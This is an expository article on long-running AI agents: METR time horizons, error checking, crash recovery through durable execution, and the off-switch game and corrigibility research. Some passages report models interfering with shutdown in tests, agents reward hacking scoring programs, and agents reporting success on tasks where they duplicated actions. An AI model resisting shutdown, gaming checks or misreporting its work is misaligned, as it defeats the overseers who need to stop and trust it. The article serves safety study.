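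Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on hard tasks and 16 hours on easy ones, and a test contains equal numbers of both at each length. The agent completes 45% of the four-hour tasks, and nearly all of those it completes are easy. If its overall hourly failure rate were constant, it would complete 20% of the eight-hour tasks, but it completes 36% because it still does well on the easy ones. The overall hourly failure rate therefore appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works through any one task.

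METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences are large. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether it will complete any particular task of that length. The outcome depends less on luck during the attempt than on which third the task belongs to, and a customer may be able to find that out by trying a few similar tasks.

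### Longer and less tidy tasks

By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite had 228 tasks, and METR expected 31 of them to take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

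METR published a replacement for its task suite on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in the first version of METR's chart, which covered models from 2019 to early 2025.

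If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a 40-hour working week, the half-life model predicts an 80% chance for a 13-hour task and a 99% chance for a 35-minute task.

METR also added open-ended tasks, and the models did much worse on those. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

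Training may explain much of the gap. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for skills like choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

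OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published two days before METR's update, reports figures from the company's researchers' daily work. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These completion rates are far lower than we would expect from METR's result. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours should complete about 95% of three-hour tasks, or 89% if κ is 0.7.

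OpenAI's success rates fall with task length in the way METR's do, more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. Tasks in the longer group take about twice as long, so a constant failure rate would reduce October's 46% to 21% and March's 23% to 5%. The longer group's actual rates were 35% and 13%. If the groups represent three-hour and six-hour tasks, a curve through the two October figures has a κ of about 0.44 and reaches 80% success only for tasks of about ten minutes. Extending a curve so far beyond its two points is risky, but Naam got a similar estimate of 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam's estimate from similar Google data is about nine minutes.

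Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly mislead people about real work. Naam infers METR-style horizons from a general index of model ability, and these are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times newcomers, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows the work might need only a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates assume that its own researchers are doing the work, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four. Naam also compares real work with an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for a model from early 2026.

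Naam's claim that the gap is widening is weaker, because OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that OpenAI itself warned of this. If researchers hand over harder work whenever the agents improve, the success rate can stay the same. Even so, a manager deciding what to delegate this month would do better to start from OpenAI's figure of 46% than from METR's figure of a working week.

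The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

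### Is 50% a useful standard?

Marcus objects that METR's graph, which uses a 50% success threshold, leaves out reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He points out that METR has no data for 95% or 99% success, and that the graph covers only software tasks.

METR stops at 80% because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would spoil the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible, no agent can score above 99%. METR expects reliability at higher levels to improve at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown together. If so, agents will reach 99% reliability at any given task length some time after they reach 50%. On the half-life model, that delay is about six doublings of the horizon. Ord put it at about four years when horizons doubled every seven months. At 3.6 months per doubling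 it would be 22 months, or 31 if κ is 0.7. These estimates assume that the trend continues, and Marcus is right that nobody has measured it at 99%.

Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from the software around the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools. That would matter for claims about language models, but it does not weaken a claim about agents, because an agent includes both the model and that software.

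In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn from its staff's peers, and that its test tasks are unrealistic. The tasks are automatically scored, involve no other agents, rarely require the agent to economise on anything, and seldom penalise mistakes.

A biased sample of people distorts the length of the horizons more than their rate of growth. If METR's people took twice as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same pace and the ratios in the table would not change. If the error grows with the length of the task, the pace and the ratios would be wrong too. This is possible because so few of the longest tasks have measured times.

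METR largely agrees that its tasks are unrealistic. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it. The open-ended tasks in the November update partly address Witkin's criticism, and the results on those tasks support that criticism.

### When errors need not accumulate

The half-life model counts only fatal errors, and whether an error is fatal depends partly on whether anything catches it. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time without any checking. If a test after each step catches nine errors in ten and the agent can redo any step that fails, about one step in a thousand goes wrong unnoticed, and the agent completes the task 90% of the time. The tests make the agent's horizon roughly ten times longer without any improvement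 to the underlying AI model.

Checking also makes it worthwhile to split up a task. On the half-life model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a 64-hour task once in 16 attempts. If the only check comes at the end, the agent does about 1,000 hours' worth of work on average to succeed. If the developer can divide the task into 16 four-hour pieces and check each one, the agent gets a piece right 84% of the time and repeats only the pieces that fail. The whole task then takes about 76 hours' worth of work on average.

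Meyerson and colleagues (2025) took this to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system completed it without a wrong move. Each call gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, the current position and the strategy, and asked for one move. The system repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion.

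A model that gets 998 moves in 1,000 right will make its first mistake after about 500 moves on average, so it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. A three-vote lead was enough to fix this because a wrong move can win only if the model makes the same rare mistake at least three times. If the calls err independently, a wrong move wins about eight votes in a billion, and the whole solution succeeds more than 99% of the time.

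The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, the position contained everything the model needed to know, and each move had one right answer, so correct votes would match. Few jobs meet these conditions. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, and neither can retrying. GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of METR's two-hour tasks and always failed on another third. With unlimited attempts and a perfect check at the end, it could have completed the tasks with mixed results, but not those it always failed.

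Retrying would still help a great deal on some hard tasks. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. An agent with a good check and several attempts would come closer to 14. Cotra adds that agents have written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months and are well beyond the agents' measured horizons. Both jobs were very well specified, and a compiler is easy to test by giving it programs to compile.

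A developer who adds tests improves the agent's surroundings without changing the model, much as Bradshaw's group recommended. But the tests have to measure whether the agent did the task. METR's staff search its runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The more reward hacks a test lets through, the less it lengthens the horizon. When no program can judge the result, a person has to. TechRadar reports that work OpenAI's agents had apparently finished sometimes contained mistakes that took substantial human effort to correct.

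Checks also have to come before any step that can't be undone. A programmer can undo a bad edit and run the tests again, but a shop that has emailed the wrong refund to a customer can't take the email back. Requiring the furniture shop's owner to approve each message before it is sent is one such check.

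## Saving and restoring an agent after a crash

An agent can also fail at a long task because something stops it partway through, even if it makes no mistakes. An agent that orders stock and waits three weeks for the delivery may well outlast the process it started in, the machine it started on and its login to the supplier's website.

### What stops an agent by accident

An agent's running process can be destroyed when the program hits a bug or runs out of memory, or when the host restarts to install an update. Cloudflare warns developers that its platform can remove an agent from memory at any time, for instance when the developer deploys new code. The platform also removes agents after roughly 70 to 140 seconds of inactivity, which can include time spent waiting for a slow model unless the developer takes precautions.

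Other accidents leave the process running but unable to continue. A login can expire over a weekend, when nobody is there to renew it. The agent can use up its budget for model calls, or the model's developer can withdraw the model, so that every call returns an error.

Hosting platforms also set time limits. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recently raised the limit on Lambda, its service for running customers' programs on demand, to 90 minutes for some background jobs (AWS, 2026). AWS says the limit was five minutes when Lambda opened in 2014 and rose to 15 minutes in 2018. AgentCore, which AWS built for agents, allows up to eight hours on small virtual machines and 14 days on larger ones, according to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*. Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, says the larger machines became an option in August.

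| Platform | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda | One call, while the caller waits | 15 minutes |
| Lambda Managed Instances | One background call | 90 minutes |
| AgentCore | One small virtual machine | 8 hours |
| AgentCore | One larger managed machine | 14 days |
| AgentCore | A machine with nothing to do | 15 minutes unless the customer changes it |
| Cloudflare | An inactive agent | About 70–140 seconds |

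These limits apply to a process or a machine, and the task can continue on another. AgentCore, for example, can resume a session on a new machine after shutting down the old one. How much of the work survives depends on what the developer saved.

Abnormal, a company that runs agents to detect malicious email, at first saved nothing during a run. The company's *Agent Reliability Is a Distributed Systems Problem* describes a queue that delivered each job to an agent and recorded whether the job had finished, but not how far it had got. If an agent failed after several steps, the next attempt started from the beginning. After too many failures, the system set the job aside for a person to investigate.

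Restarting from the beginning after a crash was reasonable while jobs were short. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of crashing the agent. A 20-step job that restarts from the beginning after each crash takes about 22 steps on average, so the crashes hardly matter. A 200-step job takes about 650 steps, and a 500-step job about 15,000. If the agent could repeat only the step that failed, the 500-step job would take about 505 steps on average.

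### Saving the whole program

Bradshaw's group wanted the platform to handle this. Their colleague Niranjan Suri led the development of Aroma, a Java virtual machine, which is a program that carries out the instructions of Java programs one by one. Aroma could, on demand, capture the full execution state of a running program, meaning everything the program needs to continue from where it is.

Ordinary Java machines could save only part of this. If an agent was comparing prices from 100 suppliers and had reached the 37th, standard Java could write the lowest price so far to a file, but it couldn't save the agent's position in the program, which was partway through the 37th comparison, inside one function that another had called. The programmer had to write extra code to save that position at chosen moments and return to it later. Aroma already kept track of the position because it was carrying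 out the instructions, and it could save it along with the data. The same ability would let an agent continue on a different machine, which was the main reason for building it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's execution state. In transparent persistence, the platform makes checkpoints automatically, without any special code in the program. After a power cut, the platform loads the latest checkpoint and the program continues from there, repeating whatever it did after that checkpoint.

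The platform has to choose how often to save. Let *c* be the time a checkpoint takes, *T* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between crashes. Saving uses up a fraction *c*/*T* of the program's time. A crash costs *T*/2 of repeated work on average, which comes to a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*cM*).

If a checkpoint takes two seconds and the program crashes once a day, the best interval between checkpoints is about ten minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then take less than 1% of the time in total.

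A checkpoint restores an agent's memory to an earlier moment without undoing what the agent has done since, so the agent may repeat its work. Repeating a calculation is harmless, but the agent may also send an email or make a payment twice. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, complains that agent frameworks advertise "durable execution" when they offer little more than checkpoints. The post appeared on the blog of Restate, which sells an alternative, but it is correct that a checkpoint alone doesn't prevent repeated payments.

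### Recording each step

Durable execution saves the result of every step that touches the outside world, instead of saving the program's memory at intervals. The technique is not specific to AI, and morling.dev explains it with purchase orders and user sign-ups. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026), by Kiran Prakash of the consultancy Thoughtworks, applies it to an example agent called Stock Replenisher, which keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. The agent gets quotes, chooses a supplier, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods.

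Suppose the part is a bearing and the host restarts on the second night of the wait for approval.

1. The stock of bearings falls below its reserve level. The runtime, which is the platform software that executes the agent's program, opens a journal for this order.
2. The program requests quotes from three suppliers. The runtime writes each reply in the journal before the program continues.
3. The program calls a model to choose a supplier, and the runtime writes down the choice.
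4. The program sends the manager a request for approval. The runtime records that the request has gone out, then stops the process, because there is nothing to do until the manager answers.
5. The host restarts that night. In the morning the manager approves the price. The runtime adds the approval to the journal and starts the program again from its first line.
6. When the program reaches the instruction to request quotes, the runtime gives it the recorded quotes without contacting the suppliers. It does the same for the model's choice and the manager's approval. Within moments, the program's variables have the values they had before.
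7. The program comes to the first step that has no recorded result, which is placing the order, and carries it out.

The journal has to record the model's choice, because a model may produce a different answer to the same question the second time. Without the record, the program could restart with a new choice and send the order to a supplier the manager never approved. Anything else that could change between attempts, such as the time of day, must also be recorded. The code between the recorded steps has to produce the same results on every attempt, or the journal will no longer match the program.

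Aroma required less work from the programmer, because it could save any Java program at any point. But a journal is small, a person can read it, and any machine with the same program can use it. A journal also removes most of the difficulty with time limits. In an example from AWS's *Basic concepts*, a Lambda function with a five-minute limit is part of a durable execution with a 24-hour limit. Lambda can start the function as many times as necessary during those 24 hours, and time spent waiting does not count towards the five minutes. The 24-hour limit is the default, and a developer has to raise it for an order that takes more than three weeks. The maximum is a year.

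A crash during a model's reply is a smaller problem, because the reply has not yet changed anything outside the agent. How much of the reply the agent can recover depends on the model's provider. According to Cloudflare, an agent can fetch a finished reply from OpenAI afterwards at no extra cost if it saved the reply's identifier. With Anthropic's models, it saves the unfinished text and sends a new message asking the model to continue. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* also shows developers how to limit the number of attempts, so that an agent doesn't retry forever if the provider's service keeps hanging.

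### The order that goes out twice

Placing the order is more dangerous. Suppose the program sends it, the supplier accepts it, and the host loses power before the runtime writes the supplier's confirmation to the journal. When the program runs again, it finds no result for this step and orders the bearings a second time.

Recording the order before sending it does not solve the problem. If the runtime wrote "order placed" and the power failed before it sent the order, the restarted program would skip the order and the factory would run out of bearings. The journal and the supplier's computer are separate systems, so a crash can always happen after one has changed but before the other has.

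A unique request key lets a restarted program safely resend an order without knowing whether the first request arrived, provided the supplier's system supports such keys. Before the first attempt, the program creates a key, say "bearings-7F3A", and the runtime writes it in the journal. The program sends the key with the order, and the supplier's system records the key and what it did in response. If the restarted program sends the order again with the same key, the supplier's system finds the key in its records and returns the original confirmation without creating a second order. If the first request never arrived, the key is new and the supplier's system processes the order normally.

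The key has to stay the same on every attempt. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and the time period in which the request falls. This lets a program recreate a lost key, but only within that period. If the period is a day, an order sent just before midnight gets a different key when the program retries it just after, and the supplier accepts both. If the factory wants two identical orders on the same day, they get the same key, and the supplier ignores one. Writing the key in the journal before the first attempt avoids both errors.

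The agent could instead check whether the first order went through. Jiapeng Li of Microsoft tested how well this works in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026). Nine models worked through 25,930 runs of tasks such as charging customers and sending emails on simulated services, while the test software interfered with the replies. Li's agents did not crash, but an agent that never receives a confirmation is in much the same position as one that restarts without a record of the confirmation.

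When the action had taken effect but the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models checked whether it had worked before retrying, and repeated it in 0.5% of runs. They repeated it in 56% of runs when the original request was delayed, because they found no sign of the action and sent a new request before the old one arrived.

Li proved that more careful checking cannot fix this. An agent cannot tell a lost request from a slow one until the slow one arrives. For example, an agent that always retries a lost request within an hour will also retry a slow request that would arrive after two. Waiting before retrying is safe only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When Li let delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour before checking completed the task without a duplicate in 84% of runs, and took about 50 minutes per run on average. Agents with request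 keys and software that attached them automatically did so in 94% of runs, and took a minute and a half.

Across the faults Li tested, offering keys on every action that needed them cut duplicates from 28% to 4%, because agents used the keys without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried, in one case by adding "-retry1" to the end. Software that stores one key for each intended action and reuses it on every attempt would prevent these duplicates.

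The agent's developer cannot add keys to somebody else's service. In Li's test, only two of the eleven kinds of action that needed a key accepted one, and Li thinks that many real services do worse. Without a key, the best course may be to ask a person. The strongest models duplicated about 30% of the actions they could check but 13% of those they could not, because they usually turned to the simulated human operator when they had no way to check. A company also cannot rely on an agent's own reports to reveal duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

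### What recovery leaves wrong

A task can still go wrong even if the runtime restores the agent perfectly, because the journal holds only the replies the agent received. If a supplier's system accepts an order for 500 bearings but books only 300 because of an internal error, it may still return a success message. The runtime will record that message and reproduce it after every crash. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call this partial success, and recommend checking that the result has all the required properties, not just that it exists. Here, the program should look up the order and compare the quantity. Somebody has to write such a check for each kind of action, since software cannot work out a request's purpose from the request alone.

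Information can also go out of date while the agent waits. A supplier may raise its price after the manager has started reading the quote. Andreenko (2026), in *There Is No Now*, gives a similar example with software. An agent writes version 17 of a change, then produces version 18 while a person is reviewing version 17. Every component works correctly, but when the person clicks "approve", the system releases version 18, which that person has never seen.

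Durable execution makes this kind of mistake easier to make, because it lets a program continue after days or weeks as though no time had passed. To prevent it, developers can tie the approval to a specific version or quote and have the program check just before acting that nothing has changed. In the bearings example, the program would ask the supplier to confirm the approved price and return to the manager if it had gone up. Cloudflare suggests a cruder safeguard for conversations. If an interrupted reply is more than a few minutes old, the developer may want to save it without letting the agent continue, since the user may no longer expect an answer.

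**New code in the middle of a task.** Changing the ordering program while an order is in progress can make the order's journal unusable. If the new version asks for a credit check before it requests quotes, the restarted program will look for the credit check's result and find a supplier's quote instead. AgentCore avoids this within a session by keeping the version it started with until the session's machine shuts down. But a machine running for 14 days may still have a bug that the developer fixed on the second day. For longer tasks, the developer has to keep the old version available or write instructions for converting old journals.

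Undoing a step is even harder. Zhang and Jiang use a journal to reverse an agent's edits to files, but they note that it cannot reverse the agent's actions on outside systems. If the factory no longer wants the bearings, the program has to send a cancellation, which is a new action that the supplier may refuse.

### When the model is retired

An agent that works for years will probably outlast its model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and recommends a replacement. Every request to a retired model fails. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran Anthropic's office shop in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic retired it in February 2026, a year after releasing it. The next model to run the shop, Claude Sonnet 4, lasted only a little longer. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers that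 automations they had built with Make's software using Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they switched models.

Sixty days' notice is enough for the bearings order. It takes less than four weeks, so an order already under way at the announcement would finish before the model became unavailable. But an always-on agent, or a durable execution that runs for a full year, will quite likely need a new model at some point.

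The journal makes it easier to switch models partway through a task. It contains the old model's answers, so a restarted program can replay the completed steps without calling the old model, and needs the new one only for the remaining steps. The new model can also read the saved messages, tool results, plans and notes.

The agent's reasoning may not survive a crash. Claude models work through a problem before answering, and Anthropic returns this reasoning to customers in encrypted blocks, which the harness sends back with the next request. Neither the customer nor another company's model can read these blocks. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on some Claude models, each block is tied to the instructions, the list of tools and every message before it. If the harness has changed any of these, it has to leave out the affected blocks or the request fails.

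A developer who expects to change models should therefore have the agent write down its reasons in ordinary text while it works. If the new model has to decide what to do when a supplier fails to deliver, a note that says "Chose the second supplier because the cheapest could not deliver before the 20th" is much more useful than one that says only "Chose the second supplier."

A change of model can also change how the agent deals with a missing confirmation. In Li's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 never repeated an action when it could check that the action had already taken effect, while Microsoft's smaller MAI-Code-1.1-Flash did so in 43% of such cases. When requests were merely delayed, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and Opus 5.5 duplicated 68%. A company that switched models halfway through a task could thus make its agent more or less likely to order twice, even with the same instructions.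 The tests it reruns after a switch should therefore include half-finished tasks.

Anthropic has committed to preserving a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after it retires the model. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats this commitment for Claude Opus 3, which was retired in January 2026. But only Anthropic holds these weights, so customers cannot use them to restart an agent.

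### Is accidental termination still an obstacle?

Accidents no longer have to stop agents from doing long-lived work. A developer can rent a service that keeps a task running through crashes, restarts and time limits for up to a year, and can move the task to a new model if the old one becomes unavailable. This supports the view of Bradshaw's group that the platform should protect agents, though the service records a task's steps rather than capturing the program's full state, which Aroma did.

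Accidents may never have been the main obstacle. In 2001, banks and airlines already ran systems that had to survive power cuts, and their databases kept logs so that they could recover. Builders of agents could have used the same methods, though with more work than Aroma would have required. Few did, perhaps because few agents had tasks worth the effort.

The remaining danger is greatest for the work that Bradshaw's group called critical. An agent that only reads and reports can repeat a step after a crash with little harm. One that spends money or contacts customers needs services that detect repeated requests, and many services do not. A manufacturer could sensibly let an agent watch its stock all year, provided that a person looks into any order the agent cannot confirm.

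## Stopping an agent on purpose

Suppose the manufacturer's stock agent misreads a catalogue and starts ordering bearings by the crate instead of by the piece. The journal that lets the agent survive a power cut also makes it harder for the manager to stop it. Bradshaw's group counted easy termination among the weaknesses of agents, but it is the feature this manager would most want.

Easy termination is useful even when an agent isn't malicious, because agents make mistakes that nobody foresaw and a person who can end a run can limit the damage. A manager who can halt the ordering agent within a minute of noticing a problem can also risk giving it a larger budget than one who has to phone a software company first. Easy termination might therefore lead people to give agents more important work, although Bradshaw's group expected the opposite.

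### Accidents and orders

The 2001 complaint was about a passer-by who finds the power switch. It conflates whether an agent survives accidents with whether it keeps running when someone entitled to stop it wants to do so.

An agent can recover from crashes and still stay stopped when someone stops it on purpose, but it has to be designed to do both. Durable-execution software restarts a program whose process has disappeared, and a process that the manager killed looks much like one that crashed. If the manager kills the ordering agent at six in the evening, the runtime may start it again a minute later. To stop it permanently, the manager has to record the decision where the runtime checks before restarting anything, for example as a "cancelled" entry in the order's journal. The runtime will then not resume this order, but it will still resume all the others after a crash.

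| Design | After a crash | After a passer-by cuts the power | After the manager orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical agent of 2001 | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Restarts whenever its process disappears | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes |
| Restarts unless the journal holds a stop order | Resumes | Resumes | Stays stopped |

The last design needs a way to check who is giving the order. If anyone could write "cancelled" in the journal, a rival could shut down the factory's purchasing. But if only one manager could, the agent might order bearings all night while that manager slept.

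The right balance depends on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. On many factory floors, anyone can hit a machine's emergency stop, but restarting the machine takes a deliberate reset. That arrangement would suit the ordering agent, which can be paused for an hour with little harm, much better than an agent that controls a patient's medication.

### The off-switch game

All this assumes that the agent won't interfere with the stop order. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. An agent that pursues only its goal has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if it doesn't fear death, because it usually can't reach the goal once stopped. In researchers' tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

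*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when an agent would want to leave its off switch working. The game is played by a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is.

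Suppose a hotel offers to buy 40 tables from the furniture shop at a steep discount. Let *u* be the value of the deal to the shop's owner, in thousands of dollars. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that *u* = +10, and a 40% chance that the hotel won't pay and *u* = −20. The owner knows the hotel and can tell which is true.

- If the agent accepts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
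- If the agent switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If the agent asks, the owner allows a good deal and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking does at least as well whatever the numbers are. A rational owner who knows *u* allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative, so asking yields max(*u*, 0), the larger of *u* and zero. For every possible *u*, that is at least *u* and at least 0. Averaging over the agent's uncertainty preserves both inequalities, and therefore

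E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0),

where E means the average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of asking, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Asking is strictly better whenever the agent thinks that *u* could be positive and could be negative. An agent that expects to be right still has this reason to ask, although the reason gets weaker as its confidence grows.

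The result depends on the owner's decision carrying information about *u*. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would lose this advantage. For example, if the owner tossed a coin, the hotel deal would be worth −1 on average, which is worse than switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore want the agent to treat a person's attempt to stop it as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

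### Fallible owners and confident agents

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the deal is good or bad, asking about the hotel deal is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

That is better than switching off as long as the owner errs less than about 43% of the time. The margin shrinks quickly if the agent is more confident that the deal is good:

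| Agent's confidence in the deal | Value of accepting at once | Value of asking a perfect owner | Owner's error rate at which asking stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

An agent that is completely certain of *u* gains nothing by asking even a perfect owner, and loses by asking an imperfect one. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

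Their own model of human error is kinder than a fixed error rate, because it assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of asking over the best alternative is

Δ = *σ*² × E[π′(*u*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here π(*u*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *u*, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly the person's decisions respond to that value. *C* is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to ask when it is less certain and when the person's decisions respond more strongly to *u*. It has less reason to ask when it holds a strong opinion and the person is likely to overrule that opinion.

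A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), drops the bell curve and this model of error as unrealistic. It allows any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that agents designed to be very unsure of everything are less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options they have to choose from. Asking also takes the owner's time. When the agent is 99% sure of the hotel deal, asking gains at most $200 on average. That may well be worth a phone call, but the same confidence about a $10 refund would not justify interrupting the owner.

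Confidence is more dangerous when it is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that if programmers make a mistake in the agent's model of what people want, the agent may have no incentive to obey a shutdown command, because it is certain of something false and takes the command for human error. Such a mistake is also a likely reason for wanting to stop the agent. Carey recommended making shutdown depend on something simpler, such as one small module that engineers can verify.

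Even a well-designed agent may eventually stop asking. The game has a single round, and the owner's decision is the agent's only source of information about *u*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, calls a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned all it can from people about what they want, it learns nothing new from their objections. People are nowhere near having taught an agent everything they want, but an agent that wrongly believes they have may still stop deferring to them.

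### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, set out the wider problem. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, even though its goal gives it a reason to resist. They also wanted such an agent not to deceive or manipulate its makers, to repair its safety mechanisms or at least report when they break, and to make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

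They then tried to write a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, for a much simpler agent, one that works normally until someone presses a button, then shuts down. Say the agent expects to score 10 by finishing its work. If shutting down scores 0, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it scores 100, the agent has a reason to press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it.

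Armstrong's idea of utility indifference gives an agent the same score for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on, so it gains nothing by influencing the shutdown button. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to repair the button if its wire breaks, or to build helpers that obey the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the best result of the 2015 paper by Soares and his co-authors as an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The 2015 paper left the problem open.

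In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied a different part of the problem, which is that an agent that learns from rewards might learn to avoid interruptions. If its operators carry a warehouse robot indoors whenever it rains, the robot may learn to stay inside and neglect its outdoor work. They showed that some learning methods avoid this problem if the interruptions stay within certain limits. The robot then learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it. But these methods don't give a robot that can plan ahead a reason to leave its off switch alone.

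More recently, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time, while still preferring to do well for however long they run. This lack of preference differs from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two identical cups of coffee will take whichever is a penny cheaper, but someone who can't rank a career in law against one in music usually won't be swayed by a penny, or even by a modest raise. An agent that viewed its running time in this second way wouldn't accept even a small loss to delay its shutdown. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, which are far simpler than a business's email account.

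It is unclear how much of this carries over to language-model agents. The theory mostly assumes an agent that maximises a utility function, but developers don't write one for a language model. They train the model on examples and feedback, then test whether it accepts being stopped. A model can pass those tests without having the attitude they are meant to detect.

### Services instead of agents

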